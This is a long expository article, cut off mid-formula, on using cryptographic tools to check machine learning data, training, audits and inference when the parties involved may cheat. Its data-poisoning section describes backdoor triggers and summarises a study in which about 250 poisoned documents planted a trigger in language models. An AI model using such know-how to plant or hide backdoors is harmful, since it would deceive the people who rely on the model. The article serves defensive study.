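# Cryptography for Trustworthy Machine Learning When Data Providers, Trainers and Customers Have Conflicting Interests

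## The parties, their reasons to cheat, and the cryptographic tools

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the program does well on examples. Different organisations usually supply the examples, run the training, operate the finished model, and pay for answers to the questions they send it. They have reasons to deceive one another, and they cannot settle disputes by opening their files, because the files contain secrets such as patient records or the weights. Cryptography offers ways to check a claim without seeing the data behind it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, credits it with letting people and firms deal with one another without unconditional trust. She co-invented the zero-knowledge proof, one of the main tools here, and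 co-founded a company that sells another, homomorphic encryption.

Suppose several hospitals (the data providers) supply chest scans, each with a doctor's diagnosis. A company (the trainer) trains a model on them to spot early tumours, and a cloud firm (the host) runs the model. Clinics (the customers) send in their patients' scans and pay for each prediction. Because a missed tumour can kill a patient, the clinics use only a model that an auditor has certified.

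*SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), lists similar parties: end users, model owners, model builders, data collectors and a trusted arbitrator. It lists adversaries separately, but it also describes governance as a game in which each party pursues its own objectives. That description fits the hospital example better, because every party in the chain has some reason to be the adversary and no outsider is needed.

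### What each party gains by cheating

A hospital that earns a fee per scan can pad its archive with duplicates, invented images or careless diagnoses. Researchers have proposed paying for usefulness instead, with prices based on influence scores, which estimate how much one training example contributed to a model's prediction. However, Yadav (2025) reports in *The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a seller can systematically inflate these scores with a feasible amount of computation. A hospital with a competing product could also poison the data by altering scans or labels so that the model learns mistakes.

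The company pays for computing time, so it saves money by stopping the training early, skipping most of the data or relabelling a model it already had. The host can also save money by cheating once the model is in use. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a customer who reaches a model only over the internet cannot tell which version the host is running, and may be paying for a better one. The difference in quality is often hard to detect by hand. A clinic that sees forty scans a week, for example, would need a long time to notice that its tumour detector had become slightly worse.

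Clinics and auditors can cheat too. Each answer they get from the model is a labelled example, and they can train a copy if they collect enough of these examples.

| Party | Wants | Hides | Can gain by | Tool that answers it | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Payment for scans | Patient records | Selling false, duplicate or worthless data | Signatures, commitments, joint computation on hidden data | *Collecting, pooling and paying for data from providers who may cheat* |
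| Company | Low training costs | Weights, training data | Skipping some or all of the training | Proof of training | *Proving how a model was trained* |
| Company | A certificate | Weights, training data | Preparing the model for a flattering audit | Commitment before the test, then a zero-knowledge proof of the score | *Certifying a private model's accuracy, fairness and robustness* |
| Host | Low running costs | What its machines run | Serving a cheaper model | Proof of inference, or spot checks with penalties | *Proving which model produced an answer*; *Checking a sample, repeating the work, and penalties for cheating* |
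| Host | Saleable information | What it does with the data | Reading clinics' scans, taking the weights | Homomorphic encryption, multiparty computation, trusted hardware | *Keeping queries and model weights secret during use* |
| Clinics | Cheap predictions | Their patients' scans | Copying the model through queries | Only a partial answer: encryption hides the weights, but the answers still teach a copy | *Keeping queries and model weights secret during use* |
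| Auditor | Fees, a reputation | Its test scans | Copying the model during the audit, or passing it unexamined | A proof of the score that other people can check | *Certifying a private model's accuracy, fairness and robustness* |

### Why audits and explanations fail between opponents

Outside auditors usually check a secret model by sending it test queries and estimating some property, such as its accuracy. Yadav gives three objections. First, the queries and answers leak the model, since the auditor can train a copy on them. Second, the company can swap the model after the audit or use different models for different inputs. Third, the estimate depends heavily on which test data the auditor chose.

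Explanations of individual decisions are no more reliable. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that refuses a loan on a model's recommendation and must explain why. A true explanation could help the applicant prove discrimination in court, so the bank has a reason to give an explanation that nobody can contest instead. It can make decisions with one model and explain them with a more presentable one. It can also use a single model and tune the explanation method until a discriminatory decision looks harmless. An applicant could in principle detect this by comparing many decisions with their explanations, but each applicant sees only their own.

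Both methods assume a cooperative owner but are applied to an owner with something to lose. Yadav's alternative requires the developer to state the value of the property and attach a cryptographic proof that it was calculated correctly for one fixed, hidden model. This prevents the copying and the swapping. It leaves the third objection mostly unresolved, because the calculation can be correct even if the test data is badly chosen.

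### Hashes, signatures, Merkle trees and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 256-bit value that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal. "Hello" with a capital gives a value beginning 185f8db3. If a hospital publishes the hash of its image archive and somebody later alters one pixel, the archive's hash will no longer match the published one.

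A digital signature shows who produced a file, which a hash does not. The hospital keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. It signs each scan with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Under the usual standard of security, as given by Balan and colleagues, even an attacker who has collected many signed messages cannot feasibly make a valid signature for a new one. The company therefore cannot add its own images to the collection and attribute them to the hospital.

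A Merkle tree lets the hospital commit to a large archive with a single hash and still prove that any one item belongs to it. With four scans, the hospital hashes each one to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, then hashes *h*₁ with *h*₂ and *h*₃ with *h*₄. It hashes those two results together to get the root, which it publishes. To show that the third scan belongs to the archive, it supplies the scan, *h*₄ and the hash of the first pair. The checker uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the published one. For a million scans, the proof needs only about twenty hashes.

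A commitment fixes a value while keeping it secret. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) writes this as com = Commit(*m*; ρ), where a party computes com from a message *m* and a random string ρ, then publishes com. The scheme is hiding if com reveals nothing about *m*, and binding if the party cannot feasibly open the same com to a different message. A plain hash of the diagnosis "benign" would not hide it, because anyone can hash the two possible diagnoses and see which one matches. If the hospital hashes the diagnosis together with a long random string, this attack fails. To open the commitment later, the hospital reveals both the diagnosis and the string.

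Commitments also settle disputes about timing. If the company commits to its weights on Monday and the auditor draws the test scans on Tuesday, the company cannot have fitted the model to those scans. The commitment stays in force after the audit, so the clinics can check later predictions against it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose the prover wants to show that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour to a verifier who cannot tell the colours apart. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. A prover who can see a difference always answers correctly. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times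 in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ without revealing which ball is red.

The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. It is complete, because an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds. It is sound, because a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. It is zero-knowledge, because the verifier learns only that the statement is true. In the version that Yadav and colleagues use, soundness must hold even if the prover deviates arbitrarily from the protocol, and zero knowledge must hold even if the verifier does.

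For a model, cryptographers write the statement as a relation *R* between a public part *x* and a private part *w*, called the witness. Say the host wants to prove a prediction to a clinic. Then *x* contains the published commitment, the clinic's scan and the answer, while *w* contains the weights and the random string ρ. The relation holds when two conditions are met:

1. com = Commit(weights; ρ), so these are the weights the auditor certified;
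2. the model with these weights gives this answer on this scan.

Without the first condition, the proof would be nearly worthless, because it would show only that some set of weights produces the answer, which is true of almost any answer. This is why designers typically pair zero-knowledge proofs with commitments, as *ZKBoost* (2026) notes in its account of provable training.

A proof that a witness exists is weaker than a proof of knowledge, which shows that the prover actually holds one. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with SHA-256. There are more 257-bit inputs than 256-bit outputs, so anyone can prove by counting that two inputs have the same hash, even without knowing such a pair. Proofs about training need to be proofs of knowledge. In *ZKBoost*'s definition, a prover who passes must know a dataset and a model that the stated algorithm derived from it.

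Most systems for machine learning also aim for succinctness, meaning a short proof that takes far less work to check than the original computation. ExpProof, Yadav and colleagues' system for explanations, took up to a minute and a half to produce a proof for small neural networks. Checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was 13 kilobytes long. Succinctness and secrecy are separate properties, although the labels often don't distinguish them. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that many blockchain products with "zk" in their names use short proofs about public transactions and hide nothing.

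The ball game needs a verifier to take part and toss coins. Designers usually replace his coin tosses with values derived from a hash of the messages so far, which the prover cannot control. The proof is then a file that any clinic can check on its own.

### Computing on data that stays hidden

A zero-knowledge proof requires one prover who holds the whole witness. When the secrets sit with several parties, none of whom will show them to the others, the tool is secure multiparty computation, a protocol by which they compute a joint result from their separate inputs. Let three hospitals have 12, 7 and 20 patients with a rare tumour, and let them want only the total. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it modulo 100 (that is, keeping only the last two digits), and hands one share to each hospital, itself included:

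| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (12) | 55 | 81 | 76 |
| Hospital B (7) | 30 | 44 | 33 |
| Hospital C (20) | 91 | 8 | 21 |
| Announced sum | 76 | 33 | 30 |

Each hospital adds the shares it received and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 139, which is 39 modulo 100, the correct total. No hospital has seen another's count. But if A and B share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from 39 and learn C's, because multiparty computation does not hide what the result itself reveals. Allen and colleagues note that it also leaves no proof that an outsider could check.

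Homomorphic encryption suits a different arrangement, in which one party owns the data and another computes on it. A clinic can encrypt 3 and 4 by adding the secret numbers 58 and 91, again modulo 100, and send the host 61 and 95. The host adds these without seeing the original numbers and returns 56. The clinic subtracts its two secret numbers and gets 7. This toy scheme can only add. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply, which in principle lets a host run any computation, including a neural network, on encrypted scans. Encryption alone does not ensure that the host runs the right computation. If the host added 5 to the ciphertext, the clinic would get 12 instead of 7, and decryption would not reveal the error.

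Trusted hardware replaces most of this mathematics with a special processor. Allen and colleagues describe its two main properties, isolation and remote attestation. Isolation prevents even the machine's operating system from reading or altering the protected program. Remote attestation provides a signed statement that links an output to the code that produced it and can be checked remotely. A clinic's software could compare the program hash in that statement with the hash of the program the auditor approved, and release the scan only if they match.

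Secure processors require the clinic to trust more parties. It relies on the chip's manufacturer, which could issue false attestations. It also relies on the cloud firm to keep intruders away from the machines, because the chip's designers focused on resisting hostile software and gave up some protection against physical attack for speed. Multiparty computation depends instead on the parties not colluding. According to Allen and colleagues' comparison, zero-knowledge proofs depend only on the hardness of mathematical problems.

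That last foundation also needs watching. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards body NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Many succinct proof systems rely on elliptic curves and others only on hash functions, but the companies did not name the affected algorithms, so the public cannot yet tell which proofs, if any, are weaker. A break in the underlying cryptography would let a cheat prove false statements or open one commitment to two different models.

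Most practical homomorphic encryption relies on a separate problem, Ring-LWE, which concerns grids of points called structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examines a new quantum attack on some versions of that problem. The group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest parameters of the NIST lattice standards, which puts it out of reach of any machine. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of those standards to do nothing for now. But the attack becomes more effective as the algebraic structure grows, and homomorphic schemes generally use much larger structures than the NIST standards do, so their users have more reason to follow the research. CIRG recommends building systems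 in which one scheme can quickly replace another, which seems sensible for a diagnostic model whose certificate has to last for years.

### Genuine inputs, correct computation, good results

A clinic that is told its supplier's model is "cryptographically verified" may think this means that the scans were real, that the software ran as advertised, or that the diagnoses are reliable. These are different guarantees, and cryptography helps much more with some than with others.

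It gives correct computation most directly. Allen and colleagues call this computational integrity and write it as Output = Program(Input). Once the program, the input and the output are strings of digits, whether the equation is true depends only on those strings, so a relation *R* can express it.

No computation on a scan's data can establish whether the data accurately represent the patient's chest. A signature can show which hospital vouched for the scan and that nobody has altered it since. Allen and colleagues similarly note that a protocol can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but the website may still be wrong about the weather. Anyone relying on the data must still trust the source, or the scanner if the signing key is inside it.

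Whether the model is good depends on how well it performs on future patients. Cryptography can prove its score on a given set of test scans, but predicting future performance from that score requires a statistical inference, which fails if the company could shape the model around the test. Luck and colleagues built a model that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind, even though every proof in the audit could be valid. Their remedy is to require test data that is independent of the model and of everything it was trained on, rather than a stronger proof of computation.

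### Curious parties and malicious ones

Any claim that a protocol is secure depends on assumptions about how the parties will misbehave. An honest-but-curious party follows every step, then tries to learn what it can from the messages it received. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, including sending wrong values, stopping halfway, or running different software.

The hospitals' addition protocol works against curious hospitals but fails if one of them lies. If hospital C waits for the other two announcements and then announces 31 instead of 30, A and B compute a total of 40 and cannot detect the error, while C knows that the true total is 39. To withstand this attack, the protocol needs additions such as commitments to the shares and proofs that each announced sum is correct, which take more time and communication.

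Assuming good behaviour may be a reasonable way to avoid that overhead between the departments of one hospital, but between parties with conflicting interests it leaves out most of the problem. Of the ways to cheat in the table of parties, the curious model covers the host that reads scans and the clinic or auditor that learns the model from its answers. It doesn't cover false data, skipped training or the use of a cheaper model, where a party makes money by breaking its agreement. Secrecy makes matters worse because the threat of a lawsuit or a lost reputation deters cheating only if somebody can discover it.

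A protocol can make different assumptions about each party. Luck and colleagues assume a malicious company that can submit any weights and data, and an auditor who follows the protocol but may try to learn private information. They chose the milder auditor for simplicity, and say that a proof system with zero knowledge against malicious verifiers would remove the restriction. They also note that research on data poisoning ordinarily assumes a company defending itself against outsiders who corrupt its training data, whereas in an audit the company is the attacker and can corrupt all of its own data if that helps it pass.

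Even a protocol with full protection against malicious parties cannot stop them from lying about their inputs. Cryptographers usually define this protection by comparison with an imaginary trusted official who collects everyone's figures in private, adds them up and announces the total. A protocol is secure if a cheating party can achieve nothing with it that they could not also achieve with the official. A hospital with 7 patients could have told the official that it had 70, and a secure protocol would likewise include the 70 in its total.

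## Collecting, pooling and paying for data from providers who may cheat

A protocol that correctly adds up false figures is of little use to the company, so the company needs some evidence about the data before computation starts. The simplest evidence is a signed record of where each file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the best-known format for such records. Leica, Sony and Nikon have built cameras that produce these records, and OpenAI attaches them to images its systems generate.

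### What a signed record of origin shows

A C2PA record, called a manifest, is stored inside the file it describes. Balan and colleagues explain that it holds assertions about who made the file, when, where, with what tool and from which earlier files. The camera or program signs these assertions. If the earlier files have manifests too, a reader can trace a picture back through all its sources. An assertion can also state whether the owner allows AI training on the file, which matters to a company that collects pictures in bulk.

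The manifest must be tied to its file. A hard binding stores the file's hash, so any change breaks it, even a harmless one such as saving the picture at lower quality. A soft binding stores a fingerprint of the visible content or relies on an invisible watermark. It survives such changes but is less secure. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that attackers can craft a different picture with a matching fingerprint, which is then linked to the original's history.

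Even with a perfect binding, the assertions may be false, because a signature shows only their origin. A hospital scanner that signs its images would also sign a scan of a plastic test dummy. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that months later one of Adobe's checking tools still marked the signature as valid, another approved tool marked it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

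Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures to how the standard combines its cryptographic components, rather than to the components themselves. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional. The signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. Certificates also expire. An image from a pilot scheme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. Expiry would be a problem for a training archive, which an auditor may need to examine years after the hospitals supplied it. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

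To protect privacy, C2PA lets a device leave parts of a file unsigned so that the owner can delete them later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves GPS data unsigned, so an attacker can insert a false position without breaking the signature. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a better scheme, which keeps the position among the signed assertions and lets the owner prove only that it lies within a given distance of a public landmark. A hospital could use the same method to show that a scan came from a certain region without naming the clinic.

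### Proving that an edited image came from a signed original

Hospitals rarely hand over a scan exactly as the machine produced it. They may crop out the patient's name, and the scanner's signature then no longer matches the image. Under C2PA, the editing program signs the new version, but the company must then trust the program and whoever guards its key. Open-source editors usually have no safe place to keep a key.

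Datta, Chen and Boneh, in *VerITAS*, replace the second signature with a zero-knowledge proof. The public part of the statement is the edited image *x*, the edit *f* and the camera's public key *vk*. The witness is the original image *w* and its signature σ. The relation holds when

*f*(*w*) = *x* and SigVerify(*vk*, *w*, σ) = 1.

The company learns that the published scan was cropped from one that a genuine scanner signed, but learns nothing about the missing part.

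The hash is the slowest part to prove. A camera signs a hash of the photo, so the proof must show that 90 megabytes of hidden data hash to the signed value. Ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 mix their input with operations that take a lot of computation to prove. VerITAS first multiplies the image by a random matrix, which shrinks it to 4 kilobytes using only additions and multiplications. It then hashes the result with Poseidon, a function designed for such proofs but still too slow to prove on the whole photo. Datta and colleagues report a proof for a 30-megapixel photo in under an hour, for about $2.42 in rented computing. When the signer is a powerful server instead of a camera, it can do more of the work in advance, and the proof takes under five minutes and costs about nine cents. A reader's browser checks either kind of proof in about two seconds.

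VerITAS needed up to 120 gigabytes of memory, but its successor, HyperVerITAS, can run on a good laptop. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) used it to prove the cropping of a 33-megapixel image in 6.6 minutes with 27 gigabytes, on a machine where VerITAS ran out of memory above 4 megapixels. They also found that when VerITAS proves a conversion to grey, a reader can reconstruct much of the original by combining the grey image with the rounding error that VerITAS publishes for every pixel. HyperVerITAS commits to the errors instead and proves that they are small. Both systems need cameras that compute the new hash, which existing cameras do not.

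A permitted edit can still mislead the company. For example, a hospital could crop a tumour out of a picture and label the rest "healthy". The signature and proof would still be valid, and the company could not tell, because the proof hides what the hospital removed.

### Adding up contributions without seeing them

Hospitals that will not release scans in any form can still train a model together by federated learning. The company sends the current model to every hospital, each hospital trains it on its own scans, and each returns the resulting change in the weights, called an update. The company averages the updates into a new model and repeats the cycle. Google used this method to improve autocorrect on Android keyboards without collecting what people typed. But researchers have reconstructed training images from single updates, so the company should see only the sum of the updates.

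The hospitals could split their updates into random shares, as in the addition protocol of the previous section, but each hospital would then have to send every other hospital a share as large as the model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) describes a protocol that avoids most of this traffic by using random masks that cancel out. For example, suppose hospitals A, B and C have 12, 30 and 8 cases of a rare tumour. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 417 for A and B, 268 for A and C, and 905 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it, modulo 1,000.

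| Hospital | True count | Masks | Sends to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 417 + 268 | 697 |
| B | 30 | − 417 + 905 | 518 |
| C | 8 | − 268 − 905 | 835 |

The three messages add up to 2,050, which is 50 modulo 1,000. Each message alone looks random, so the company learns only the total. For a model with millions of weights, each pair agrees on one short seed, which a generator expands into millions of masks.

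If hospital C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks remain in the other two messages and spoil the sum. The hospitals prepare for this with threshold secret sharing, in which any group of at least a set size can recover a secret and a smaller group learns nothing. For a threshold of two, C draws a random straight line (in modular arithmetic) whose height at zero is its secret seed, and gives each of the others a different point on the line. Two points are enough to find the line and recover the seed, but a single point is compatible with every possible seed. If C drops out, the other two hospitals combine their points, and the company removes the leftover masks.

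This repair lets the company cheat in a new way. It could pretend that C had dropped out, collect C's masks, and then unmask C's message when it arrived. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every hospital add a personal mask and split it among the others using the same threshold scheme. The others help the company remove a hospital's personal mask if it has reported, or its pairwise masks if it has dropped out, but never both.

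### Checking that a hidden number is in range

Masks also hide mistakes and lies. If hospital C reports 90 cases instead of 8, the total becomes 132, and the company cannot tell whether anything is wrong or which hospital is responsible. If the hospitals agree that none of them could plausibly have more than 40 cases, C can commit to its count and prove in zero knowledge that the committed number is between 0 and 40.

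One way to build such a range proof is to write the number in binary. A digit *b* is 0 or 1 exactly when *b*(1 − *b*) = 0, and proof systems handle equations of this kind well. Six binary digits cover the numbers from 0 to 63. C proves that its count *x* and 40 − *x* can both be written in six binary digits, which is true only when *x* is from 0 to 40. The true count of 8 passes, since 8 is 001000 and 32 is 100000. A count of 90 fails both tests, because 90 is too large for six digits and so is 40 − 90, which wraps round to 950 modulo 1,000.

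A false count of 40 still passes the check, because its binary form is 101000 and the difference is zero. The total then rises from 50 to 82. The proof only limits the exaggeration to 32 cases. A narrower range would limit it further, but would also exclude an honest hospital with an unusual number of patients.

Several systems combine secret totals with checks of this kind, and differ mainly in who does the checking. In *Prio* (2017), by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, each participant splits its number and its proof between a few servers run by different organisations, and the servers check the proof together. The numbers stay secret if at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if all of them are. *RoFL*, by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, and *ACORN*, by Bell, Gascón and colleagues, both from 2023, need only one server. They make participants prove that their model updates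 are small, since one huge update can outweigh all the others. *EIFFeL* (2022), by Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, supports any check that the parties can write as a public program, and participants help to verify one another's hidden updates.

When a check fails, one version of ACORN abandons the round, so a single hospital can halt the training as often as it likes. Another version identifies the cheater and removes its contribution, but needs more rounds of messages. *Armadillo* (2025), by Ma, Guo and colleagues, removes cheaters in three rounds. It guarantees that malicious participants can affect the result only by misreporting their inputs within the allowed range.

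### Poisoned data that passes the checks

Misreporting a patient count within the allowed range does limited harm, but a model update has millions of entries, which leaves far more room for manipulation. A hospital can relabel some malignant tumours as benign, train honestly on the relabelled scans, and send an update of normal size. The update passes every range proof, but the model learns to miss malignant tumours. Such data poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal it.

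A provider who supplies only a tiny fraction of the training data may still be able to do disproportionate damage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on language models of several sizes. About 250 documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish were enough to make every model produce gibberish in response to the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The finding may not carry over to subtler attacks or much bigger models, because producing gibberish is a simple and mostly harmless behaviour and the largest model had 13 billion weights.

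Buyers can inspect open data. If a provider commits to a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the buyer opens a random 1%, there is about a 92% chance that the sample will contain at least one poisoned document. The inspector must still recognise it, and a mislabelled scan or a slightly odd sentence may look ordinary. Secure aggregation persuades honest hospitals to take part by hiding their examples from everyone outside the hospital, but it also means that nobody outside can check a hospital's examples for poisoning.

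#### Giving less weight to outliers

Robust aggregation tries to limit the damage without identifying which updates are poisoned. Suppose five hospitals propose changing one model weight by 2, 3, 3, 4 and 900. The mean is 182.4 but the median is 3, so taking the median makes the extreme value harmless. Krum similarly keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours. Both methods assume that most participants are honest, which is risky in a market where anyone can open several accounts. FLTrust avoids this assumption by having the company train an update on a small trusted dataset of its own and count hospitals' updates more heavily when they point in a similar direction.

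FLTrust works well only if that dataset is good. *martFL* (Li and Li, 2023) tested it when half of the possible categories dominated the company's own examples. It reached 67% accuracy at sorting questions by type, compared with 89% for the paper's own method. On photographs in ten categories it scored 10%, no better than guessing. With 40% of providers malicious, one setting of Krum still reached 85% on the question task when the attackers scrambled their updates. But when they planted a backdoor instead, 67% of the poisoned inputs produced the answer the attackers wanted.

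These figures reflect what Li and Li describe as a conflict between inclusiveness and robustness. A hospital that treats children or a rare population sends unusual updates for good reasons, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers may also remove those updates, even though they may come from the data the model most needs. Robust aggregation also has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides, so a system that combines the two must compare them in encrypted or secret-shared form.

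#### Proving facts about a hidden dataset

A provider can also prove properties of its whole committed dataset, for example that no two scans are identical or that each has a valid scanner signature. Balan and colleagues suggest proofs of bias or representativeness at the first stage of their pipeline, before training begins. Such proofs are good at exposing lazy cheating, such as padding an archive with copies, but a provider that invents data can make it fit any statistic the buyer asks about.

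Later stages cannot repair the data either. A proof of training on committed data shows only that the company used the scans as agreed, even if those scans were poisoned. The company can also prepare the data itself so that a bad model passes an audit (data forging). Checking whether a diagnosis is right requires a second doctor's opinion or a biopsy, and if the result matters enough, somebody has to pay for one on a random sample of cases.

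### Buying data before seeing it

Payment brings in more data and gives providers more reason to cheat. It also creates a problem for honest traders, because the company wants to examine the scans before it pays but no longer needs to buy them once it has a copy. Buying data without examining it is risky even when every seller is honest. Xu (2025), in *Better Incentives*, compared intensive-care records from twelve hospitals and found that, for ten of them, adding records from at least one other hospital made predictions of patient deaths worse.

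Xu's remedy, SecureKL, compares two hospitals' datasets under multiparty computation. It trains a simple classifier to tell which hospital a record came from, then uses the classifier to estimate how much the datasets differ. The hospitals see only that estimate. SecureKL needs no assumption about the model they will train, and it led to better choices of partner than sharing a small sample of records or summary figures about age, sex and race. But a seller could also invent records that resemble the buyer's.

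*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which either side may break the rules. The company wants to improve its model, a hospital owns scans, and both want to know how useful the scans would be. The protocol has four steps.

1. An outside authority checks that the scans are authentic and publishes commitments to them. The company commits to its weights.
2. The hospital picks a small set of scans to represent the archive, 50 out of 1,000 in the tests. The company names 20 scans at random, and for each one the hospital proves in zero knowledge that it lies close to a member of the chosen set. The hospital therefore cannot show only its best material.
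3. A reduced version of the company's model runs on the 50 scans in three blocks. The parties compute the first block jointly, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hospital runs the second block and the company runs the third, and each proves that it did so correctly.
4. A last joint computation combines the model's predictions with the hospital's labels and gives both sides a single score.

The score is φ = α*l* + β*u* + γ*d*. For the new scans, *l* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are; *u* is the model's uncertainty; and *d* measures the scans' variety. The company chooses the weights α, β and γ.

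Wong and colleagues gave up some secrecy and some certainty to make this practical. The hospital sees the weights of the middle block, and the company sees that block's outputs. Another authority checks in advance that a known attack cannot turn these outputs back into recognisable images. The proofs in the third step cover a random sample of the calculations, chosen so that a party that falsified 15% of the results would have a more than 85% chance of being caught.

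| Test images | Weights in the reduced model | Time once the parties start | Time including preparation | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,968 | 45 seconds | 13 minutes | 436 gigabytes |
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 83,126 | 66 seconds | 13 minutes | 381 gigabytes |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 1,727,588 | 15 minutes | 56 minutes | 1.6 terabytes |

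Almost all the traffic consists of random numbers that the parties can prepare before they know the data. But both parties ran on one computer in these tests, so the traffic never crossed a network. Sending 1.6 terabytes at a gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. The models were also weak. The reduced model for 100 categories was right only 5% of the time, and its scores correlated loosely (0.63) with those of the full model.

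The score itself has a deeper problem. It treats a high loss as a sign of value, because a model has most to learn from cases it gets wrong, but a false label also raises the loss. If the model gives a 95% probability that a growth is benign and the hospital's label agrees, the usual measure of loss is about 0.05. If the hospital changes the label to "malignant", the loss rises to about 3.0, nearly sixty times as much. The protocol would compute this inflated score correctly and securely. To prevent this, PrivaDE needs the authority in the first step to vouch for the diagnoses before the cryptography begins.

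### Exchanging the data for money

Once the hospital and the company have agreed on a price, each fears going first. Wong and colleagues propose a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money until a condition is met. The hospital encrypts its scans with a key *k*, sends the company the location of the encrypted file, publishes the hash of *k*, and proves that *k* decrypts the file. The company then pays into the contract. To collect the money, the hospital must publish *k*, which the contract checks against the hash. The company can then use *k* to decrypt the scans.

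The contract can also hold deposits from both sides, so a party that walks away after learning the score loses money. The exchange protects medical records poorly, because publishing *k* on a blockchain lets anyone who obtains the encrypted file decrypt it.

martFL, Li and Li's system, sells model updates instead of scans. The company first trains a reference update on its own small dataset, encrypts it homomorphically and sends it out. Each hospital, having committed to its own update, combines the two under encryption and returns the result. The company decrypts a single number, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two updates point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite ones. It sorts these scores into groups, rejects the lowest, and accepts a few middling ones at random. For the next round it replaces its reference with the purchased update that performed best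 on its own examples, so that it doesn't go on buying only what resembles the data it already has.

The company then publishes the weight *k*ᵢ that each chosen hospital's update will have in the new model, which also sets the hospital's share of the reward. It deposits the reward and a penalty in a smart contract. Only then do the hospitals hand over their updates *u*ᵢ, and the company must prove that

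new model = old model + *k*₁*u*₁ + … + *k*ₙ*u*ₙ.

If the proof fails, the hospitals receive the penalty as well as the reward. The proof covers a fixed number of randomly chosen entries, so the work it requires doesn't grow with the size of the model. Each call to the contract took less than a tenth of a second and cost under a quarter of a US cent at 2023 prices. In the tests with an unbalanced starting dataset, the company bought between 30% and 54% of the available updates per round. The largest models had about three million weights, and there were 20 or 30 participants.

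martFL also held up well against free riders, who own no useful data and submit the difference between the last two models that the company sent them. Its accuracy fell by only 2.8% as their share rose from 30% to 80%. It is weaker against the buyer. Li and Li assume a company that follows the protocol but would like to pay less, and they prove only the final sum. Nothing shows that the published weights match the scores. A dishonest company could also give a hospital a low weight, collect its update, and privately build a second model that uses it in full.

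### Pricing each provider's contribution

When many hospitals contribute to one model, they need a rule for dividing the money. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, pays each participant its average contribution over all the orders in which the participants could join. Suppose a model scores 50% with no extra data. Hospitals A and B hold copies of the same archive, which raises the score by 20 points, and C's scans add 10 more. Whichever of A and B joins first gets credit for the 20 points, and each joins first in half of the possible orders. A, B and C are therefore each worth 10 points, which add up to the total gain of 30.

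B can exploit this rule by opening a second account and selling the same archive twice. Three accounts then share the 20 points, at 6.7 each, so B collects 13.3 instead of 10. Comparing commitments or hashes would expose exact copies only if the hospitals had computed them in the same way, and B could defeat the comparison anyway by making small changes to each scan. The calculation also requires a separate model for every combination of contributors, which means more than a million models for 20 hospitals. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier system that learned to estimate Shapley values instead, but it still needed about 16 hours of multiparty computation for 2,000 small images.

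Influence scores avoid the retraining. They estimate how much the error on a test set would change if one training example counted slightly more. In a common version the score of example *z* is

*g*ₜₑₛₜ · *H*⁻¹*g*_z,

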